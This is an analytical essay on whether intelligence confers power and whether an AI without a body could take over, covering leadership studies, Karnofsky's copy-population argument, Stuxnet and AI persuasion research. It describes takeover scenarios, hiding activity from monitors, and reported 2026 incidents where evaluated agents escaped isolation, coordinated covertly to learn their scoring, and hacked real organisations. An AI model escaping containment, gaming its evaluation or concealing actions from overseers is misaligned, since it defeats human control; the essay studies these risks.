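In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking is far more intelligent than the cat and could devote his career to feline psychology, but he can't make the cat go in if it doesn't want to. Cegłowski argues that an AI would start in a similar position, because it would sit on a server and have to talk to people to achieve its goals. Einstein could have picked his cat up, but he would have been using force rather than intelligence, and the cat might have fought back hard.

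MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) replies that an AI, like anyone else, could hire someone online to catch the cat. It adds that people are easier to influence than cats because they act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so an AI could persuade, hire or blackmail them through speech or text alone. Hawking had nurses and assistants and could have asked one of them. The example is therefore poor evidence that a mind without a working body is powerless. But getting such help depends on already having staff or the money to hire someone. The power of such a mind depends on whether it can get people to cooperate, and the example is little evidence about that.

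Cegłowski also cites a case in which a whole group of humans failed. In 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull the emus that were damaging farmers' crops. The birds scattered, and the army gave up after killing far fewer than it had hoped. MIRI answers that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People used to fight rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control. The Australian government later paid hunters a bounty for each emu, and they claimed more than 50,000 bounties in six months of 1934. This partly supports MIRI's answer, though emus are still common in Australia.

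### Test scores of people in power

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists gaps she sees in the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. One is that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for trustworthiness also help people gain power, and an AI might have none of these. The usual argument depends on the assumption that a lead in intelligence will eventually outweigh any disadvantage in the rest, and Grace knows of no reason to believe this. She observes that Mensa, a society for people with very high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". By her rough figures, people with an IQ of 130, which is in about the top 2 per cent, earn $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ.

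*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow spread of intelligence in many of the samples. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the better leader about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, assuming that both qualities follow a bell curve. Such research often measures leadership by how people rate a manager or by which member of a small group takes charge, so these results only partly bear on power over a country or an army.

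Sweden has data on the intelligence of people who later gained power, because its army tested nearly all young men while military service was compulsory. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked these tests to later careers. Business Insider's *An uncomfortable view on what really makes a CEO successful* reports that the data covered men drafted between 1970 and 1996, about 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The army had tested the men's reasoning and verbal comprehension, and had interviewed them to assess other traits. On intelligence, those other traits and height combined, the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population. He ranked lower on intelligence alone. *What IQ Do Most CEOs Have?* (2026), from the commercial testing site RIOT IQ and so a weaker source, gives the Swedish figure as the 83rd percentile, or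 an IQ of about 114.

The data covered more than a million men, so over 50,000 of them matched or exceeded the median large-company chief executive on the combined measure. Sweden has far fewer large companies than that. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary but not sufficient for getting to the top. In a 2014 version of the study, they reported that large-company chief executives were in the top 0.2 per cent for pay, and that the executives' traits explained less than a quarter of the pay gap between them and other people.

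The study leaves out women, covers only one country, and measures success by pay and company size. It also can't distinguish people who tried to become chief executives and failed from those who never wanted to. According to Science Norway, the researchers suggest that many of the smartest people may think the pressure and uncertainty of the job are not worth the money. If so, the data understate how much intelligence would help someone determined to gain power.

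Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used data on Sweden's entire population to study all its municipal politicians and national legislators, including about 53,000 people who won municipal seats. It found that politicians were on average significantly more intelligent than the people they represented, and also scored higher for leadership. Family advantages do not explain this, since the pattern held when the study took family background into account. But the difference is one of averages, and Grace describes the distribution of intelligence among elected representatives as "a slightly shifted curve". The Swedish test scores again cover only men, and most municipal politicians work part-time and have little power as individuals.

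These studies suggest that intelligence helps people gain power, but not that the cleverest people rule. A reader of Patel's essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The Swedish data suggest this is very unlikely. Adams and colleagues also found that chief executives who scored higher on the three traits earned more, with no sign that the benefit levelled off. But the correlation was relatively low, so much of the difference in pay must have had other causes.

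### Small differences between people

Intelligence could have a strong effect even if the correlation among people is weak. Taller professional basketball players are not much better than shorter ones, but nearly all professionals are tall, and a team of people of average height would lose badly to them. Statisticians call this restriction of range. When the people in a sample differ little in some trait, other causes account for most of the differences in their success, so the trait correlates less with success. Judge, Colbert and Ilies corrected for this because managers, for example, differ less in intelligence than people in general do.

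People who think intelligence is decisive apply the same reasoning to the whole human species. Yudkowsky has written that the entire range from "village idiot to Einstein" would be a small dot on a scale that began with an amoeba. If he is right, studies of humans say little about what a much larger gap would do. A standard formula shows how large the change could be. If the correlation is r, and we widen the spread of intelligence k times while everything else stays the same, the new correlation is

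r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

If the correlation between intelligence and leadership is 0.27 among humans, it would rise to 0.94 in a group with a spread of intelligence ten times as wide. Intelligence would then account for nearly all the differences in leadership, compared with about 7 per cent among humans.

However, this result is weaker evidence for the power of intelligence than it seems. The correlation rises only because intelligence varies more, and each additional point of intelligence still improves leadership by the same small amount. An agent ten standard deviations above the human average would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. If the relationship stayed linear, its leadership would be 2.7 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 290 already reaches. Restriction of range therefore explains why the human data can't rule out a large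 effect, but it provides no evidence that there is one. The effect would be large only if the benefits of intelligence grew faster beyond the human range, for example because a more intelligent agent could do things that no human can.

The benefits of intelligence might also shrink at higher levels. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed in 1985 that a person's influence in a group should peak at an intelligence somewhat above the group's average, because the other members have trouble following someone much more intelligent than they are. An AI might avoid this problem if it could explain its ideas more simply than many clever people do.

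Grace questions whether humans are so alike in ability. In chess, a player whose Elo rating is 400 points higher than the opponent's can expect to score about ten times as much. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points. She estimates the gap between amateurs and a program that makes random moves at 400 to 2,800 points, so the human range could be as wide as the gap below it. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. If human players had occupied only a tiny part of the scale, programs should have overtaken the best soon after catching up with the weakest.

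The estimate for random play comes from guesses on a question-and-answer website, and chess is only one skill. The estimate also measures how far random play falls below human play, while the argument about superintelligence depends on how much better than humans a player could be. Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom" and notes that it varies by task. Noughts and crosses has none, because a person can already play it perfectly. Nobody knows how much there is in politics or business, where success often depends on events that can't be predicted far ahead.

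### One inventor and a country of inventors

In an essay of May 2026, Patel distinguishes the power of intelligent individuals from that of intelligent groups. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty in 1833 and lay in an unmarked grave. Trevithick's inventiveness brought him little power. But Britain had many people like him, and Patel argues that this helped the country build an empire and outcompete less advanced states.

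Patel draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that people's IQs are only modestly correlated with their own incomes, while countries' average IQs are strongly correlated with national outcomes. Jones thinks this is because a person's intelligence benefits others as well as themselves. He believes more intelligent societies save more and cooperate better, which lets them organise large projects. Someone of average ability in such a society can earn more than a brilliant person elsewhere.

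The correlation between countries is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Some national IQ figures come from small or unrepresentative samples. Wealth also pays for schools, food and medicine that raise test scores, so it could be a cause of high scores as much as a result. The number of intelligent people in a country is not enough to determine its power. In 1840 China had about 400 million people, roughly fifteen times as many as the United Kingdom, and presumably far more people with Trevithick's talent. Britain still defeated China in the First Opium War, partly with steam-powered gunboats, because of what its engineers, investors and navy had learned to do together.

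Experiments with small groups have produced conflicting results about how much a group's performance depends on its members' intelligence. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving visual puzzles and dividing limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, but the average intelligence of the members and the intelligence of the cleverest member only weakly predicted how well a group did. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions and if no one dominated the conversation. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) later ran similar experiments and found that individual intelligence explained most of the difference in performance between groups.

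Grace uses the Manhattan Project to show what the difference between a person and a group means for AI. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though one of them was the mathematician John von Neumann, whom colleagues regarded as extraordinarily intelligent. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat more intelligent than one human should not be able to match what an entire society achieves. It might contribute a lot to one research project, but it would not produce better weapons than everyone else put together.

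### A society of copies

Grace's conclusion applies to a single AI, but the owner of a program can run many copies of it. Cegłowski argues that people worried about AI treat intelligence as a property of individual minds when it is spread across a whole civilisation. He writes that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again. MIRI thinks this argument favours the machines. It asks readers to imagine a separate Einstein on each server instead of one enormous Einstein, so that a single rack of computers holds several villages of them. Each Einstein could quickly pass on what it learned to all the others.

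Patel also expects AI to compete as a group. He thinks automated firms will outcompete everyone else the way successful companies ordinarily do, without any single AI needing to outthink humanity. Grace thinks the risk of takeover depends on how capable AI systems are in total. Systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. How soon the total might become large enough depends on how many copies people can afford to run and what they use them for.

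The comparison with a society assumes that the copies would work together. Copies of a program have the same abilities and dispositions, but they may not want the same outcome. Two identical agents that each wanted money for themselves would be rivals. Users may also give copies conflicting jobs, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller. To act as a group against their users' wishes, the copies would need a shared goal that mattered more to them than their separate instructions. They would also need a way to tell genuine copies from impostors and altered copies.

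MIRI's picture also assumes that copies can easily share what they learn. In most language models now in use, a running copy does not change the model. When one copy works out something new, other copies benefit only if they can read its notes or the developer includes the discovery in later training. Sharing notes may still be faster than teaching people, since a copy can read a long set of them in seconds.

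Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes, which limits how much they gain from working in large numbers. Suppose n copies each estimate something, such as the cost of a project, and then take the average. If the variance of each copy's error is σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and a hundred copies reduce the variance to a hundredth. When ρ is 0.5, even a million copies only halve it. Copies that divide up a large job could still finish it much sooner, so this limit matters most for decisions where copies check one another's judgement.

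Even perfect cooperation would not give a group everything a society has. Cegłowski's chip designers could agree on every detail of a microchip, but they could not make one without a factory. A village of Einsteins on a server could not make one either until it gained access to a factory.

### Power that others grant

Patel uses Trump as an example of power that rests on authority and trust. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. His intelligence could help him obtain and use this authority, but it did not create it.

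*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on LessWrong, calls such authority granted power and contrasts it with inherent power, which is part of the person. People can hold much granted power without being clever. A rich person controls a fortune because a bank responds to the right password or signature, and an heir to a throne may need only the right parents. The essay suggests that intelligence matters most for gaining power that nobody meant to grant. Its title uses a term from computer security for getting more rights on a system than its administrators intended, usually by exploiting a flaw.

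According to the essay, people gain power roughly in proportion to the power they already have, which is a serious obstacle for a newcomer, however intelligent. Suppose an investor starts with $1,000 and earns 20 per cent a year, while an established rival has $1 billion and earns 5 per cent. The newcomer would need about 103 years to catch up. Doubling its money every year would reduce this to about 21 years, but few investments can sustain that return on large sums. The essay nevertheless suggests that a sufficiently large lead in intelligence could allow sudden, drastic jumps in power, perhaps through a new technology. It leaves open whether any individual human has ever made such a jump.

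Intelligence also helps people modestly in gaining granted power by legitimate means. Swedish parties and voters chose politicians who were more intelligent than average. In the meta-analysis by Judge and colleagues, leadership was more closely related to how intelligent people seemed than to how they scored on tests. This may mean that followers reward the appearance of intelligence, or that they assume anyone in charge must be intelligent. In the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), Judge says that politicians must rally public opinion and will fail if they can't present a compelling vision. He thinks Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan were charismatic partly because both were extroverts. An earlier meta-analysis by Judge and other colleagues (2002) found a correlation of 0.31 between extraversion and leadership, slightly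 higher than the figure for intelligence.

People with granted power still depend on others to carry out their decisions. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who planned the invasion of Ukraine largely in secret and relied on reports about how Ukrainians would respond. No one had the power to contradict him, so informants, spies and senior officers reported what he wanted to hear. Elkus argues that an AI without a body would depend even more on other people, who would mislead it, cheat it and behave unpredictably. He accepts that this does not decisively refute AI takeover scenarios. A more intelligent planner might have noticed that the reports were too favourable, but it would still have needed an honest source to learn the truth.

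Experience may bias both sides in this dispute. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests that political leaders are hard to convince about superintelligence because they know how much depends on holding the right office, and have rarely seen anyone get around this by being clever. People who worry about AI are often self-taught outsiders who have relied on their own intelligence, and the essay raises the possibility that they underestimate the importance of office for a similar reason.

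An AI's granted power would depend on what people allowed it to do. Grace points out that AI systems may have no right to own property or vote, and that payment for their work would normally go to their owners. An AI could still receive more authority because it was useful, much as an able employee gets a promotion. But employers also want to know what an employee will do with that authority. Grace thinks AI systems are at a serious disadvantage here, because people do not understand them well enough to be sure of their values. A company might therefore give an important job to a less capable system whose behaviour it could predict.

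## What can a program do with only a network connection?

Even an AI that people trusted with money or an official role would have to act through something. Most AI systems have no arm or vehicle, only a connection to other computers, so people often respond to warnings about AI by saying that a program on a server can't hurt anyone because it can't touch them.

### The objection in 2023

This reply spread in early 2023, when ChatGPT had just introduced millions of people to large language models. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post from that April, names three well-known writers, Scott Aaronson, Michael Shermer and Noah Smith, as people who found it inconceivable that AI could end the human race. The post describes newcomers to the debate as fixed on the idea, in its own summary, that "computers don't have arms and legs so they can't hurt us". The three writers made different arguments,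 and two of them have since changed their minds.

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, the economist and blogger Noah Smith (2023) argued that there was no plausible way for a chatbot to cause human extinction. "All they do is talk," he wrote. He listed ways in which humanity could die out quickly, such as nuclear war, engineered disease and extermination by robots, and considered whether text could lead to each of them. In his view, an LLM could start a nuclear war only if the person with the launch codes asked it whether to fire. It could tell a human what to do but not a robot, because robots don't act by reading text. If it explained how to make a weapon, it would only repeat what a determined person could already find in a library or with a search engine.

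Smith thought the remaining route, persuasion, was technically possible but would not change the danger much. If some people would release a disease because a stranger paid them to, he reasoned, a human fanatic would sooner or later pay them. This shows that the danger exists without AI, but AI could still increase it by making attempts more frequent or more skilled. A reader objected on different grounds, saying that hardly anyone in AI safety believed the LLMs of 2023 would destroy the world and that the worry was about what later systems would be able to do.

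Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training larger models, and to Yudkowsky's demand for a complete shutdown. His response did not mention bodies. He wrote that the causal story from the training of a GPT-5 to the sudden death of his children "still has a few too many gaps". He could imagine the missing steps, but he could equally well imagine a story in which GPT-5 saved the world.

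In a 2017 column, Shermer, the publisher of the magazine Skeptic, argued mainly that AI had developed gradually over decades, so people had plenty of time to build "fail-safe systems". He also pointed out that predictions of the apocalypse had all failed so far. He later answered Yudkowsky in an essay for Skeptic, which classed Yudkowsky as an "AI Dystopian".

### Two changes of mind

Aaronson was the first to shift his position. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI announced their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Aaronson read a draft. He wrote that events had borne out enough of Yudkowsky's warnings that any open-minded person should move towards Yudkowsky's view. But he still felt there must be "practical bottlenecks" that the book had not fully accounted for in its scenario, where an AI builds robot factories and releases self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's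 surface within days. In the comments he added that he couldn't rule out AI agents taking charge of critical infrastructure and weapons within two years.

By September 2026 Aaronson had gone further. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), he recalls that twenty years earlier, sceptics in his field used to say they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, or when AI solved the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks both have now happened. He concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that "you and I were wrong about it".

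Aaronson's reasons concern what AI can do with symbols, in proofs and on computer networks. They are strong evidence against the view that such abilities were decades away, but weaker evidence about his earlier doubt, which was whether factories and new physical technologies could follow as fast as the book's story requires. He doesn't return to that question in the later post.

Smith's change of mind is more directly about actuators. In December 2025, Smith (2025) still wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that the behaviour of a superintelligent AI seemed as unknowable as human treatment of anthills would have been to ants five million years ago. A few months later, in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he explained what he had got wrong in 2023. He says his argument was correct about chatbots but not about LLMs in general, because he had overlooked their other uses. LLMs can write computer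 code, since code is a language too, and people can set them up to write and run it without supervision.

An AI that only produces text can still act through computers, which makes "all they do is talk" a much weaker objection. An ordinary sentence has no effect until a person reads it and decides to act on it, but a computer can run a line of code without anyone making that decision. The software around an AI agent checks its output for text in an agreed form, such as the name of a tool and the values to give it, and then runs that tool. The same method works for a robot if another program converts the text into motor commands.

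Researchers were already building such systems when Smith wrote his first post. Sienicki and Sienicki cite ReAct, in which a model alternated written reasoning with actions in a test environment, and Toolformer, in which researchers trained a model to call other programs and use their results. They add that neither project showed that a model could reliably operate critical infrastructure. Smith was right when he wrote in 2023 that LLMs couldn't connect to a bank "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do", but companies then built LLMs that could.

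Smith now worries about machines that already run on software. Modern tractors, harvesters and food-processing equipment depend on it, and he expects AI to write nearly all of this software before long. An AI could then stop the machines with a malicious update, and he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks. That seems too soon, because the world's grain stocks normally cover three or four months of consumption and many older machines would keep working. But the example shows how a program without a body could have an enormous physical effect through equipment that people built and connected for other reasons. This is not among Smith's greatest fears, since several companies make competing AI systems and farmers could probably ask a different one to repair the damage.

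He has kept part of his old view. He writes that robots are still rudimentary and that AI will need humans "as its agents in the physical world for years to come".

### Why would an AI need a robot body?

Yudkowsky was answering the objection long before ChatGPT. In his essay on the power of intelligence, he asks why an AI would need a robot body when humans got from bare hands to spacecraft by thinking. In 2022 he described a more specific route, which Smith quotes. In this scenario, an AI with Internet access orders proteins from companies that make them from emailed DNA sequences, then bribes or persuades someone to mix them. The mixture becomes a tiny factory that can build more advanced machinery.

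In this story, the program itself only sends messages and makes payments. A company's laboratory makes the proteins, a courier delivers them and a person mixes them. The story therefore counters the claim that a program needs a body of its own, but every step before the last depends on people and their equipment. The last step requires a technology that nobody has built, which is the kind of bottleneck Aaronson wrote about.

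*Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that replies of this kind are probably wrong, because an AI would not need exotic inventions to end the world. Ordinary advances in drones, robots, cyberweapons and bioweapons would be enough if an AI could plan how to use them together. This makes the scenario more technically plausible, but someone has to manufacture the drones, robots and bioweapons, so an AI would first have to gain control of them.

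Yudkowsky and Soares answer this question most fully in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page published to accompany their book. They say that being on a computer connected to the Internet "isn't much of a limitation", because an AI could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It could also get help from people, as crime bosses have done from prison. They expect some companies to put AI in charge of robots without any prompting. They argue that people who picture an AI as stuck in a box are failing to imagine it being even as resourceful as they would be in its place.

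The comparison with remote workers helps show what a network connection offers. Someone working from home can write software, trade shares, manage staff, order goods and sign contracts. But much of this depends on accounts that an employer or bank opened after checking the person's identity. A stranger with the same laptop and connection can lawfully do much less. A hacker acts without permission, but how much a hacker can reach depends on how well other people have protected their systems.

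### Skilled people on another planet

A single remote worker is not much of a threat to civilisation, but the case for concern is stronger when there are many. The best-known version of this argument is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the Internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore also about an equally large population of AIs without bodies.

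Karnofsky deliberately leaves superintelligence out of this argument. Each AI in it is about as capable as a human working from a computer. What makes them dangerous is how many there could be, and he estimates the number from the computing power that a company would need to develop the first one. Developers train a model once, at great expense, and can afterwards run copies of it on the same computers. If training takes C operations in total, and a copy performs r operations per second for a time T, the number of copies is

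N = C / (r · T)

Karnofsky assumes that training the model takes 10³⁰ operations (C) and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second (r). Dividing C by r gives 10¹⁶ seconds, so the computing power that trained the model could run it for about 317 million years, or run some 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky notes that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve members of the US armed forces. It would be 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

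The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If the company trained the model over one year, it could run about 317 million copies on the same computers. If it had enough computers to finish training in three months, it could run about 1.3 billion.

Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power a transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological systems such as the brain. Karnofsky assumed that a human-level system would arrive around 2036, earlier than the report's central estimate, and chose values to fit that date instead of using the central ones. His figure for the computing power needed to run a copy is about a tenth of the central figure. Using the central figure for running a copy, but keeping his figure for training, would reduce the result to about 32 million copies, still more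 than ten times the size of the US armed forces. He notes that using the central values for both would increase the number of copies, because training would need far more computing power, but the system would also arrive later.

The calculation counts only arithmetic operations. Running a model also takes memory and the capacity to move data, so computers built for training might support fewer copies than calculated. The argument also assumes that the owner would use all this computing power to run copies, and that there would be enough useful work for them. Karnofsky suggests that they could earn money as scientists, software engineers or financial traders, then rent more computers and grow to billions. But three hundred million new traders would each earn less than a successful trader does today, because they would compete for the same profits. Scientists often have to wait for experiments.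 Karnofsky acknowledges that it is hard to say how quickly the copies could make money or develop new technologies.

Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on the assumption that the copies act together against humans. He states it as a premise, that people for "some weird reason" keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would do so to other essays. Besides a common goal, hundreds of millions of agents would need a shared and accurate picture of the world, and some way to divide up the work and change plans when something went wrong. Armies need large staffs for this even when every soldier wants to win. Karnofsky argues that if the copies did coordinate, having many rival companies and governments own them would not protect humans, because the outcome would depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.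 Smith's hope that farmers could call on a different AI depends on the AIs not all acting together in this way.

The comparison with another planet also understates how vulnerable the AIs would be to humans. People on Earth could cut the connection to that planet, but they couldn't reach its inhabitants. The AIs would run on servers that humans could switch off, in buildings that humans own and supply with electricity. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very reassuring, since a large population of them could probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown.

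In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide, which US officials believed was based in Russia, locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline from thousands of miles away. The company's pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The attackers never took control of the pipeline, but the company shut it down for about five days as a precaution. Thousands of filling stations ran out of petrol, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. A few skilled people with an Internet connection thus caused a fuel shortage on another continent, but they did so through the company's own decision to shut the pipeline, which the company could reverse.

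### Software that broke machines

Stuxnet is the best-documented program to have destroyed industrial equipment. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010, after it had spread to computers around the world. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at very high speed. Stuxnet put the rotors under stress by running the motors far above their normal speed at one time and slowing them almost to a standstill at another. Meanwhile it played back recordings of normal readings, so the staff saw nothing wrong. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* uses this deception as a model for how an AI might hide its activities from human experts.

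The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. International inspectors had seen Iran remove about that many in late 2009 and early 2010. Centrifuges of this design often failed anyway, so the true number is uncertain. Although Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, the program had damaged machines in a guarded plant without anyone touching them.

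Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times interviewed officials who had taken part and reported that the two countries had developed the program together. President George W. Bush started the operation in 2006 and President Barack Obama continued it.

According to Sanger, the planners first used another program to map how the plant's control computers worked. The United States had centrifuges of the same type, which Libya had surrendered when it gave up its nuclear programme, and engineers tested the attack on these centrifuges until the machines broke. The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the Internet, so someone had to carry the program inside. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped to get it in. The developers also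 used digital certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies to make parts of the program look legitimate to Windows.

Stuxnet had very little intelligence. It followed fixed rules, checked whether it had reached the right equipment and did nothing to machines that didn't match. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, but it is thought to have damaged machines only at Natanz. Its human planners chose the target, learned how the plant worked, designed the attack and obtained access. A highly capable AI might have done much of the design and programming itself, but it would have needed people to test the attack on real centrifuges and get it into the plant, because it could have done neither through a network connection alone. Stuxnet needed no actuators of its own because the plant's engineers had already put Iran's own motors under software control.

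Attackers can operate physical equipment remotely when its control systems are reachable from outside. On 23 December 2015, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian military intelligence officers took over computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. The hackers had spent months inside the companies' networks, learning how the systems worked. They used only a network connection, which answers the objection that a program can't affect the physical world without arms and legs. But the outage was short because technicians could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

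### AI agents on live systems in 2026

People planned every step in those cases. But in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The best-known intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities at the time, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems.

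Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The isolation of OpenAI's agents had failed, but according to its technical report, the company did not find that they had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack's last day. It then moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation scored them, which METR thought explained the attack better than an attempt to steal the answers.

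The agents had a considerable advantage from the start because OpenAI had given them the computers they ran on and a task that involved hacking. They still gained access their operators had not intended, both to one another and to Hugging Face. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, they could reach more than their present access suggested. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a list of an AI's current actuators can be a poor guide to its power.

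It is also some evidence about Karnofsky's premise, because hundreds of copies that were supposed to work separately found a way to work together without a human organising them. But about 500 of the 1,200 did not take part in the attack, and his population of 300 million is about 250,000 times larger than the whole group. The agents also all wanted to understand the same test, which is a much easier goal to share than overthrowing humanity and gave them no reason to stay together after the test was over.

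Anthropic disclosed a second group of cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three of the company's models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April. The agents were meant to practise on test systems, but Anthropic had set up the evaluations incorrectly, which let them reach real ones. Mythos 5 also published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted its external cyber evaluations.

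The error makes these cases weaker evidence of a determined escape than the one at Hugging Face, because the company had left the way open by accident. They are still good evidence of how little separates a harmless test from a real attack, since the model's ability was the same in either case and only what its network connection led to was different. The malicious package also acted on computers without the agent having to enter each one, because it spread through a channel that programmers already trusted.

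Single incidents don't show how often agents exceed their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, and counted 19 such actions in total. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 14 per cent. Unsanctioned actions are not necessarily harmful, but a company using agents with the same tendency would soon see one. If each run independently had an 8 per cent chance of including an unsanctioned action, the chance of at least one in 50 runs would be about 98 per cent.

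The effects in these cases were digital. Agents entered computers, passed messages and files to one another, and got a program to run on other people's systems. Digital effects can be serious, since an intruder can steal private records or shut down a business. But none of these incidents shows an AI agent breaking a machine or cutting off electricity. Hugging Face stores software and data, so even complete control of its computers would not have given the agents a motor or valve to operate.

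An AI agent that broke into an electricity company could in principle do what the hackers did in Ukraine. It would need to find a route from the office network to the control systems and understand what each command did to the equipment. The hackers spent months on this, while the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. An agent might learn faster than they did, but success against a website is poor evidence that it could, because a mistake there usually produces an error message, while a mistake in a substation may trip an alarm or bring an engineer to the site.

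## Can a program get people to act for it?

An AI agent that can't reach a substation's controls might still persuade or pay someone who can. A dictator similarly invades a neighbouring country by giving an order that soldiers, drivers and clerks carry out. *Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post that collects replies to people who think an AI without a body is harmless, credits this comparison to Karl von Wendt. The argument is that if an AI could not change the world much without a body, neither could a dictator, because his actuators are other people.

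The comparison with a dictator shows that power does not require a strong body, or even the dictator's presence. But the dictator already has an army and a police force. On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu still ruled Romania. The next day the army changed sides and he fled by helicopter, and on 25 December a firing squad shot him. He was as clever and healthy as he had been a week earlier, but people had stopped obeying him. A program would have to get people to act for it, and then keep them doing so.

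### Money, influence and authority

The three main ways to get people to act are paying them, changing what they believe or want, and giving them orders they accept as legitimate.

To pay people, a program needs money and an account to send it from. *Memetic Judo #2* lists ways an AI could earn or steal money online, including remote work, trading and scams. Most of these also require an account. A program can rarely open one itself, so an agent usually spends from its owner's account. A cryptocurrency wallet is an exception because any person or program with its secret key can spend from it, although exchanges usually check identities before converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Some businesses, including Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, also bar agents from making transactions, according to CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*.

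To influence people, a program needs a way to reach them and the skill to change their minds. Programs are furthest along in reaching people, since hundreds of millions already talk to chatbots every week.

Authority, which Patel puts at the centre of human power, is the hardest of the three for a machine to get. The law does not recognise AI systems as persons who can sign contracts or hold office in their own right. When Albania announced an AI "minister" for public procurement in September 2025, the decree made the prime minister responsible for it. However, a program can borrow authority by impersonating someone who has it. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about 25 million dollars after a video meeting in which criminals used AI to imitate the company's finance chief and other colleagues. He discovered the fraud when he checked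 with head office after sending the money.

### What one conversation can change

The best evidence about influence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers counted only the change beyond that group's.

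| Human persuaders | Number | Change in attitude, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
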